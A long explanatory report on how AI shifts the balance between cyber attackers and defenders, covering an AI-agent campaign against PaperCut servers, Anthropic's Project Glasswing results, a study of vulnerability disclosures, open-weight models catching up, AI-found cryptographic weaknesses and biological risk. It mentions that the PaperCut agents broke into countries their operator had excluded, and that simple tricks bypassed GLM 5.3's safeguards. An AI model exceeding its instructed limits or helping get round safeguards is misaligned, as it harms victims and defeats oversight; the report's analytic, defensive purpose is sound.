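Attackers already use AI to compare patched and unpatched software. The best-documented case so far involves PaperCut, a program that schools and other organisations use to manage printing. On Thursday 27 August 2026, its maker announced that criminals were exploiting flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. The attacks had begun by 26 August, according to Beazley Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in PaperCut NG/MF* (2026), so these flaws started as zero-days. The maker released an emergency patch on Friday. The security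 company watchTowr found a way round it the same day, according to its *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day*, and PaperCut had to release a second patch.

On Monday another attacker started work. GreyNoise's *AI-orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* reconstructs what he did from computers the security company had been watching since July. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used OpenAI's programming tool Codex with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. His AI agents downloaded the announcement and the versions of PaperCut from before and after the patch, and compared them. They also built a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server to test attacks without alerting anyone.

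The attacker controlled a real server in Australia just under four hours after creating an empty workspace. He launched the full campaign on Tuesday morning. His agents broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of Wednesday they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Schools, universities and other educational organisations had 204 of the servers, probably because so many of them use PaperCut. A school whose technical staff did not work that weekend had little more than Monday to install the second patch before the campaign began.

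Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* supports the main point of this account. The company found the attacker's files, including his comparisons of patched and unpatched versions, on a server he had left open.

The campaign is better evidence that AI lets one operator attack hundreds of organisations at once than of how fast AI can build an exploit from a patch alone. The four hours do not measure that speed because the agents also searched the internet for exploits that other people had published, and GreyNoise does not say how much they relied on them. Other attackers had reached PaperCut servers sooner without waiting for a patch.

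He had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but they broke into servers in several of those countries. He gained control of the central system for user accounts at only 12 organisations, but he did not follow up every break-in and might have managed more with time. GreyNoise could not tell whether he meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access.

### From weeks to hours

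Attackers used to take much longer to exploit a published fix. Xiao and colleagues recall that WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. In 2023, the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, appeared about two weeks after the fix. The security company Mandiant analysed 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

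Recent times are much shorter. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, GLM 5.3 needed 12 hours or more for a complete attack on the browser, and the PaperCut attacker began breaking into organisations within five days of the announcement. The first two times come from experiments, and real criminals also have to find targets and avoid detection. But there are signs of wider use. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had discovered an AI system designed to analyse patches and write exploits from them.

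The measured time from disclosure to exploitation also depends on which attack is counted. For PaperCut, the first known attack came one day before disclosure, and the mass campaign came five days after. Fast patching could have prevented most of the damage from the mass campaign, but not the first attacks.

### Organisations that patch late

An exploit costs the same to write whether an attacker uses it once or a thousand times. If the PaperCut attacker's exploit had cost $2,000, like the Windows ones, that would have been about $5 for each organisation he broke into. At that price, even a small school is worth attacking. Each organisation that delays patching is another possible victim, which makes the exploit more worth writing.

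This undermines the argument that patching can wait because an attack is unlikely. Murphy and Stone call firms that reason this way "trailing-edge organizations" and note that they tend to raise spending sharply only after a successful attack. For example, only 40% of UK businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Murphy and Stone warn that matching today's best defenders will not be enough, because attackers are getting faster too.

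Unpatched older flaws also make new attacks worse. After breaking into some PaperCut servers, the attacker took over the rest of the network through two flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched. At one American high school, he controlled every account within seven minutes of first getting in.

More searching by software makers can hurt these organisations in the short term. Each of Mozilla's 423 fixes in April protected the people who installed it but gave a clue to anyone attacking those who did not. An organisation that never updates gets no protection from the fixes, while attackers can still learn from them. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall, and their experiment could not settle the question. The same model could have opposite effects on a person whose browser restarts every night and a firm that updates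 twice a year.

Some owners can't patch quickly. A hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to update a scanner's software, and a factory may have to wait for scheduled maintenance before it can stop its control system. Xiao and colleagues expect machines like these to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper. According to Cornelißen, Epoch AI is particularly worried about home routers and smartphones because their updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

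Such owners have to rely on defences that work without the patch. Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers move critical code to programming languages that prevent most memory errors, so that there are fewer flaws to patch. That will not help the scanner already in the hospital, but filtering the traffic to a vulnerable machine sometimes can. During the PaperCut campaign, a firewall from the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack on at least one server that seemed vulnerable. A hospital can similarly cut the scanner off from the internet and let only a few of its own computers connect to it.

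## Project Glasswing: what defenders did with a head start

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

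Fixing the flaws was slower. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's own search of open-source software.

### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. These were the results by 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model reported a possible flaw | 23,019 |
| The model rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
| A person assessed it | 1,752 |
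| The assessor found that it was real | 1,587 |
| The assessor agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported a high or critical flaw to the project | 530 |
| The project patched it | 75 |

The model produced the first two numbers by itself, but the others required human work. Six outside security firms did most of the assessment. For each candidate, someone had to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity again, check whether a fix already existed and write a detailed report. They had assessed 28% of the serious candidates.

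About 9% of the candidates assessed were false alarms, which partly answers a complaint in Schneier on Security that Anthropic had not revealed how often the model was wrong. Assessors also lowered the severity ratings of almost 500 real flaws. If the remaining candidates are of similar quality, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate could be too high if the assessors started with the most convincing reports.

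Reporting was slow too, and Anthropic had not yet passed on another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, had asked for findings without waiting for an assessment. Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked bugs. The table's 530 include 175 of these because the model rated them high or critical, so the 530 are not a subset of the 1,094 that assessors had confirmed.

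Maintainers then took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. By convention, the finder of a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. A project that could work on only one serious flaw at a time would fix about six in 90 days, and a seventh would become public before it had a patch. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

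This request was reasonable, because a report that nobody has time to act on doesn't protect users. But the flaw stays in the software while the report waits, and someone with a similar model may find it.

The figure of 75 patches understates the project's success. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected many more patches before the 90 days ran out. Anthropic may also have missed some patches, because projects do not always announce that a change fixes a vulnerability. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an overworked system.

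One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that could forge the certificates programs use to check that a website is genuine. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The wolfSSL developers have fixed the library, but device makers still have to pass the fix on to their customers.

### Why companies fixed their own code faster

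In May Anthropic also reported that customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that lets businesses scan their own code. They did this with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale.

Anthropic's explanation is that these companies were fixing their own code. If the maker of the clinics' appointment software finds a flaw, it can tell its programmers to fix it that afternoon, without having to persuade a stranger that the flaw is real or wait for a volunteer to have time. The comparison with the 75 open-source patches exaggerates the difference, though, because the 2,100 covered flaws of any severity and the 75 covered only high or critical ones.

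Large software makers were also releasing more fixes. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of its own patches to keep rising.

### A comparison with Chinese firms

Anthropic's counts do not show what would have happened without Mythos Preview. Other AI tools were improving at the same time, so companies might have found many more flaws anyway. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used the public CVE list to try to separate Mythos Preview's effect from that of other tools. The list is an international catalogue that numbers each disclosed vulnerability and records whose product it affects.

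Mosk studied 13 organisations with early access: the 12 launch partners, which include Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. He needed to compare them with firms that did not have the model. Chinese firms suited this purpose because Anthropic has barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from all its models since September 2025. Other large Western firms were a poor choice because some may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

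The comparison group therefore consists of 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and router makers such as Tenda. Many of them sell the same kinds of product as the Glasswing firms, such as phones, operating systems and network equipment. They also had AI tools of their own, though weaker ones. Mosk compared how the two groups changed between October 2025 and September 2026, using this equation:

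log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always having more than Tenda. The month effect accounts for anything that changed all firms' numbers together. Access is 1 once a firm officially has Mythos Preview and 0 before, so β measures the change that remains after both effects.

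Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. That is roughly 36 more per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. He found no effect when he repeated the calculation with a pretend launch in April 2025. He also found no sign that China had begun to hold back more vulnerabilities after the real launch, which would have inflated the estimate. Chinese firms were publishing more of their own flaws than before.

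The extra flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150%. Those that an attacker could exploit over a network without a password or any help from the victim roughly doubled. The increase was in flaws the firms published within three months of reserving a CVE number, so they were not just clearing out old reports.

The number of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as the number that a crash or a specially written input can confirm. This limits how much of the rise automatic checks can explain, since a company with enough experts can still benefit from a model that finds flaws these checks can't confirm.

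### How much of the increase came from Mythos Preview

The size of the estimated effect depends heavily on the method. Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, so some of the 120% increase might be due to Claude Opus 4.6, which went on general sale in February. When Mosk accounted for that release separately, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. When he compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms up to the end of May, it was about 40% and only marginally significant. That comparison covers only two months after the launch, and it may understate the effect because Anthropic gave access in April to more than 40 organisations it did not name, which could include some of the 26. A version of the main calculation that gives more weight to firms with many vulnerabilities implies that disclosures tripled.

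The most direct evidence comes from the flaws that firms' own staff found. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 of these a month before it had access to Mythos Preview, and about 32 afterwards. But reports from outsiders also rose, from 18 to 54, although independent researchers did not have the model. Publicly available AI tools probably explain part of that rise.

Mosk also followed about 7,200 outside researchers who were finding vulnerabilities in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Software makers without the model may therefore have benefited too, because researchers facing more competition at Google or Microsoft looked elsewhere. The changes per researcher were small, with those most affected reporting about one fewer flaw in Glasswing firms'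 code every two years, and an earlier downward trend may explain some of the drop.

### Why fixes seemed no slower

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors. Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least as quickly as before, and the data make a slowdown of more than about 13% unlikely. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also passed on fixes as fast as before, typically within a day.

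This seems to conflict with Anthropic's backlog, but Mosk mostly measured large companies with paid security teams, while Anthropic was reporting to volunteers. His data also covered only public flaws. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, whereas Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across his 13 firms. The groups are not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many flaws were still waiting for a fix and so were missing from his data.

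Being no slower than before is also a low standard. Before they had access, the Glasswing firms fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days.

### Did fewer flaws lead to attacks?

Finding more flaws is useful only if attackers would otherwise have exploited some of them, so Mosk checked which vulnerabilities later appeared in public lists of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers had been exploiting 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

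The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. Suppose companies disclose 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit six of them, or 1.5%. If AI helps the companies disclose 1,200 a month and attackers still exploit six, the share falls to 0.5%, but customers are no safer.

Something like this seems to have happened. Attackers kept exploiting about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed Glasswing vulnerabilities within three months. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Exploitation is so rare that his data rule out a doubling of the number but not a moderate rise or fall. The Chinese comparison is especially weak here because attackers exploited only eight of those firms' flaws within three months, and evidence of attacks on Chinese products usually emerges much later.

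The result is still somewhat reassuring. Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws, even though they could learn from each disclosure where to look and the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Mosk suggests that attackers can use only so many flaws and choose the most profitable. If so, AI could weaken that limit by letting one attacker do the work of many, as in the PaperCut campaign.

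Mosk has not shown that defenders found flaws before attackers did. If they had, the number of zero-day attacks on Glasswing firms' products should have fallen in those months, and it did not. He points out that attackers probably developed most of these zero-days before the launch, so any benefit may take longer to appear. With only about four zero-days a month across all the firms, even a large drop would be hard to detect so soon.

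Two other limits make the findings hard to generalise. Anthropic chose some of the world's richest software makers, which can hire people to handle a surge in bug reports. Mosk could see when a company published a fix but not when its customers installed it. A flaw in a clinic's computer counts as fixed in his data even if the clinic has not updated for a year.

### Forecasts and a small contest

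The National Academies judged in 2026 that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Mosk's results do not contradict this, because they come from a period when conditions were about as favourable to defenders as they are likely to get. His count of exploited flaws covers disclosures up to May, each followed for three months, when a few large companies had a better model than almost any attacker.

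A small 2025 experiment gave attackers and defenders equal tools. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered AI agents in 23 contests in which two teams attacked each other's computers while defending their own. The defending agents patched a flaw 54% of the time, and the attacking agents broke in 28% of the time. But a defender can stop an attack by breaking the service under attack, which wouldn't help a hospital that needs the service. The defenders' success rate fell to 24%, close to the attackers' rate, when only patches that kept the service running counted, and to 15% when the defenders also had to prevent every intrusion.

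Neither of the lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate. That is only weak evidence that the rates are equal, because the experiment covered just 23 contests with two teams each, and the models were much less capable than today's. The experiment does show why the number of patches is a poor measure of defence.

The balance also depends on the price of computing, which Withers considered in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. When a thorough search for vulnerabilities is expensive, rich organisations can afford it but most criminals cannot. Anthropic extended that advantage to its partners by letting them use the model free at first. As searching gets cheaper, both small defenders and small attackers can afford it. An attacker may also need to search much less than a defender. Epoch AI spent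 about $1,000 on computing for each version of Firefox that it attacked, while a defender has to pay to search the whole browser and then pay people to fix the flaws found.

### How long the head start lasted

The head start could help defenders only until attackers had a comparable model that nobody could withdraw. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that Epoch AI used against Firefox, came close to that. Its developer, Z.ai, announced it on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks and considered it so capable that the company would hold back the weights (the model's parameters) for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in the meantime, which amounted to a very short version of Glasswing. It then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, according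 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The head start lasted a little under five months, from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April to the end of August, or closer to six for partners that had begun using Mythos Preview in March. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 serious open-source flaws. To patch all of the roughly 3,900 by the end of August, they would have had to fix about 270 a week from then on.

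Whether GLM 5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on the task. On ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits, Mosk gives scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM 5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM 5.3, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. If the test conditions were similar, Z.ai had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in one release. But Anthropic had a newer model by then, Mythos 5, which Z.ai put at 78.0%.

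On 29 September, Anthropic wrote that the models it had warned about in April "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's protected models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making free models look dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published its own assessment on 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues quote as calling GLM 5.3 the most "cyber-capable" open-weight model. The exact strength of the safeguards may not matter much, because users who run the model themselves can get round them, as CAISI noted of GLM 5.2.

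Other measurements suggest that GLM 5.3 was still some way behind. It lagged by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index, which would make it comparable to the best models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. But a model can be nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits and still have a lower overall score. The security company Irregular tested GLM 5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

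The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar delay with other models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Neither completed the institute's hardest network.

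If this pattern continues, each restricted release will give defenders a head start of roughly six months. That will protect people from a flaw only if someone can find, report and patch it, and get users to install the patch, within that time. Google can do all of this for a flaw in Chrome in a few weeks. A volunteer project with a long backlog may take several months just to write the patch. If a hospital scanner won't be updated for a year, the head start will give it almost no protection.

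The end of a head start has some benefit for defenders, who, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, can use GLM 5.3 too. The model is available to the small software firms that Anthropic did not choose in April, and to Chinese and Russian companies that Anthropic does not serve. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction on access to an export control, since it left some countries' software less well defended than others'. People in the countries with access also use some of the less well defended software, including the software in Chinese-made routers.

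Two months after Z.ai released the weights, security teams were under severe pressure from a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", including flaws in the programming platform GitLab (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained, but he takes this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to fix the flaws. The timing does not prove that open-weight models were responsible, because defenders with access to the best models were also still searching, and some of the flaws they had found in spring would have been reaching the public by then.

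## Cryptography: replacing a weakened standard takes years

A six-month head start is long enough to patch a browser but far too short to replace a common method of encryption. In December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The government had already planned a move to newer methods, which it did not expect civilian agencies to finish until 2035, and it urged organisations to speed up that move.

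### What a cryptographic standard promises

Cryptography uses mathematics and secret keys to keep information private and to confirm where it came from. It protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and power grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). A cryptographic standard is a published method that any company can build into its products, so attackers can read it too. Even so, it is meant to prevent anyone without the key from reading a message or forging a signature with any realistic amount of computing power.

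When a patient visits her clinic's website, her browser and the clinic's server have to agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. The server also has to send a digital signature to show that it belongs to the clinic. Websites have long used RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography for both. In RSA, the clinic multiplies two enormous prime numbers, which takes an instant, and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to check the clinic's signatures, but the best publicly known way to forge one is to find the two primes, which would take today's computers millions of years.

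Someone who found the primes could prove it by multiplying them. An attacker can therefore check quickly whether a complete attack works, and he can practise on keys he has made himself, where no defender can watch. He could also prove publicly that his attack works, without revealing his method, by publishing the prime factors of a number that somebody else chose.

A quick check also lets an attacker search by guessing. In November a cryptocurrency executive, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper so he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* how another man used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. This was possible because a title has far fewer likely wordings than a long document, which a hash hides well.

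Partial attacks are harder to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two results from Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a signature method that the US agency NIST was considering as a future standard. That research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other sped up an existing attack on a simplified version of AES that scrambles the data seven times instead of the usual ten. AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides share a key.

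The cryptographer Matthew Green compares the HAWK and AES results in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the method, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Checking the AES result requires an expert, even with a machine-checked proof.

No quick test can show that an encryption method is secure. Proving that nobody can quickly factor a large number into its primes would also settle the unsolved P versus NP question. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a method is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, but they have to assume the problem is hard. Formally verifying a messaging program does not remove that assumption. People trust a standard mainly because many experts have spent years trying and failing to break it.

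### What the companies disclosed

The government's announcement came on 2 December in a joint statement from the White House cyber office, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US secrets. In the text published by the NSA, they confirmed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed the call to change cryptographic methods.

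The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* appeared on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics rather than in a programmer's mistake. They do not affect NIST's newest standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, and they declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

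They also did not name the affected methods. In a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, advised people to assume the worst about anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His advice strongly suggests which methods are affected, but it doesn't show how serious the weaknesses are. The evidence did not support rumours that AI had already broken RSA. Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) knew of no sign that AI had cracked modern encryption. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the labs had not done so but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

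Outsiders have little way to judge that belief. Anthropic could publish a flaw in ordinary software once the software's maker had fixed it, but publishing a flaw in a cryptographic standard may not be safe for many years. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, which leaves everyone else with only fragments of information.

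### Whether to slow the research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every lab had complied. The companies mentioned neither a request nor a pause in their joint statement. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

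Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, had argued against a slowdown the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes between delaying the publication of a discovery and delaying the discovery itself. Nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few labs, so a pause by honest researchers would not stop others from finding it. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two labs, which cite her in their statement, also have a commercial interest in carrying on.)

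The case for a pause is stronger here than for software. Mozilla can fix a Firefox flaw within weeks of a lab finding it. But if a lab turns a weakness in RSA into a complete attack, defenders can do little beyond what they were already doing, while a thief who stole the work could use it at once. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared this kind of theft by China.

That argument applies mainly to perfecting attacks on old methods. Research on their replacements is much more useful to defenders because it can expose a bad design before anyone depends on it, as it did with HAWK. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing and installing new ones. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

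### A timetable that runs to 2035

The maker of the photo component in the earlier example could fix it alone by adding one line. A cryptographic method, however, has to be the same at both ends of a connection. If the clinic's server switches to a new method that a patient's old phone does not support, the two must either fall back on the old method or stop communicating. Many organisations therefore have to agree on a replacement before any of them can rely on it.

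The current replacement began as a response to quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster. According to the R Street Institute, the mathematician Peter Shor found a method in 1994 that would let a powerful enough quantum computer break widely used encryption. In 2016 NIST began choosing "post-quantum" methods, which should resist such machines. It published the first three final standards in August 2024, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026).

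In June 2026, White House budget director Vought set out the next stages for civilian agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. National security systems, which handle classified information, follow a faster schedule that the NSA described in October.

| Date | Civilian agencies | National security systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | Find out where they use old methods and plan replacements | From 2027, new commercial systems must be able to use the new methods |
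| 2027–2028 | Run trials and convert some priority systems | |
| 2028–2030 | Change how the most important systems agree on keys | Phase out old systems that can't use the new methods by 2030 |
| 2031 | Change digital signatures in those systems | |
| 2035 | Finish the remaining systems | |

The last civilian systems will therefore change about 11 years after the first standards were ready, and about 19 years after NIST began choosing them. The discoveries of 2026 have made some organisations hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to convert their systems over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. But they are rich software companies with no hospital scanners or power-station controllers to replace.

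Equipment like that may last for decades. A device usually checks a signature before it installs an update, so that it accepts updates only from its maker. The instructions for that check may sit in a chip that nobody can alter. If the signature method fails, an attacker can sign a malicious update, and the maker can't safely repair the device with an update. In its advisory of 2 December, the NSA warned that buying equipment without the new protections could lead to costly hardware replacement later.

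### Messages that attackers have already recorded

A software patch protects a computer as soon as someone installs it, but a new encryption method protects only messages sent after the change. The NSA reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

Whether this matters depends on how long a message has to stay secret. Suppose that it must remain private for S years, that its sender will switch methods in M years, and that a practical attack will arrive in T years. Some recorded messages will become readable too soon if:

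S + M > T

Suppose a clinic finishes switching in four years and a practical attack arrives in 20. A card number that expires after five years would be safe, because 5 + 4 is less than 20, but a medical record that should stay private for 50 years would not. Switching today would protect the clinic's future messages, but the clinic could not recall any records that a spy copied last year, and those would still become readable 30 years too early.

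The civilian timetable puts key exchange before signatures, perhaps because an attacker who breaks an old key exchange can read years of past messages, whereas a forged signature is useless against a system that has stopped accepting the old method.

The clinic pays for new equipment, but the patient suffers if the clinic delays, and she probably won't know that anyone recorded her messages. Governments and universities pay much of the cost of testing new methods. The owners of old devices pay to replace them, although neither they nor the manufacturers made a mistake in choosing what was then an approved standard.

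### One failure can affect every user

Cryptography has far fewer weak points than software. A defender of Firefox has to worry about flaws in millions of lines of code, while most public-key cryptography in use depends on a few mathematical problems, which experts can concentrate on for decades. But a failure also has much wider effects. Shor's discovery threatens all seven of the common methods that Vought's memorandum lists as vulnerable to a quantum computer.

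One remedy is a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. If a browser and a server combine an elliptic-curve key with a post-quantum key, a recorded conversation stays private as long as either method remains unbroken. Vought permits hybrids but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

The new methods need this kind of insurance too. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's only finished post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, relies on problems about such grids being hard to solve, and so does one of its two signature standards. Cryptographers had believed that the work a quantum computer needs to solve these problems grows exponentially with their size, n. With the new method, the work grows much more slowly,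 as n raised to a power of log n, so larger keys add less protection than expected. This research is separate from the weaknesses that the labs kept secret.

Aaronson concludes that, if the result is correct, these problems are no longer hard for quantum computers in theory. He adds that the attack is apparently impractical even on a large quantum computer. Goldwasser agrees that it would need astronomical resources and notes that it does not improve on known attacks that use ordinary computers. NIST reviewed the work and remained confident in its standards.

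### Paper attacks and replaceable algorithms

Most attacks that cryptographers publish never threaten real users. Suppose a cipher has 2^128 possible keys and someone finds an attack 1,000 times faster than trying them all. Even with that attack, a machine that could test a billion billion keys a second would need about ten billion years. The published results of 2026 fit this pattern, since the AES attack covered a simplified version, nobody had deployed HAWK, and the lattice attack needs a machine that does not exist.

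The lack of a practical attack is a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't justify waiting. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve. If replacing a method takes ten years, its users have to start at least ten years before an attack becomes practical. Starting that early will sometimes waste money on replacing a method that would have lasted, but waiting for a working attack would expose everything sent in the meantime.

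A better objection is that the next replacement need not take as long. Vought requires agencies to make their systems "cryptographically agile", so they can change methods with little disruption. An administrator would choose the method in a settings file instead of waiting for programmers to rewrite the software. For a website whose visitors use up-to-date browsers, this could turn a project of several years into a routine update.

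Cryptographic agility makes a replacement faster to install, but a tested replacement has to exist first. Devices also need this agility built in before the emergency, with enough memory and processing power for methods that nobody has designed yet. One of NIST's new signature methods, SLH-DSA, does not depend on lattices and could serve as a fallback, but its signatures can take up tens of kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. That may be too much for a small sensor with a slow connection.

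The ability to switch methods can become a weakness. In a downgrade attack, an attacker interferes as two devices connect so that they choose an old method the attacker can break. Vought therefore advises agencies to make sure they can set devices to refuse old methods, but a hospital can't refuse them while its scanner supports nothing else.

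## Biology: screening DNA orders and responding to outbreaks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about". He fears biological attacks more than hacking mainly because an infectious disease can spread from person to person by itself. A weakness in an encryption method can last for years, but it does not spread between devices by itself.

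Once released, a contagious agent spreads without further effort from the attacker. Defenders have to detect it, then vaccinate and treat huge numbers of people. Amodei argues that unless they are extremely fast, much of the harm will come before they can respond. He worried less about hacking because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and because he saw some hope that defenders could keep up with AI attackers if they invested enough.

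He also fears that AI will give dangerous skills to people who now lack the discipline to acquire them. Someone who can make a biological weapon today is probably a trained scientist with a career to lose. If 10,000 people in the world wanted to start a plague and one in 100,000 of them knew how, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.1. If AI raised the share to one in 1,000, the expected number would rise to ten without anyone becoming more violent.

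The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that such people may not use the help, because a biological attack takes months of patient work and could infect the attacker. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since even an extremely rare motive only has to arise once.

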